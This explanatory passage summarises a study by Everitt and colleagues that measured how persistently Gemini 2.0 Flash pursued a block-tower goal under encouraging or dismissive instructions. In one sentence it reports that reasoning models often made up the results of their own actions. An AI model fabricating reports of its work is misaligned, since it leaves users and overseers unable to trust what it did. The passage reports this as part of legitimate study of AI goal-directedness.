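Everitt and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to build towers from blocks, and told it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks, but the encouraged model still fell well short of what its abilities allowed. If persistence came only from instructions, encouragement should have closed more of the gap.

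Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced. Everitt and colleagues ran theirs in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions. Developers have good reasons to train newer agents to stop less readily, because an agent that measures each block once and moves on is little use for long jobs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their score could become a training target, and add that developers already have plenty of incentives to make models more goal-directed.
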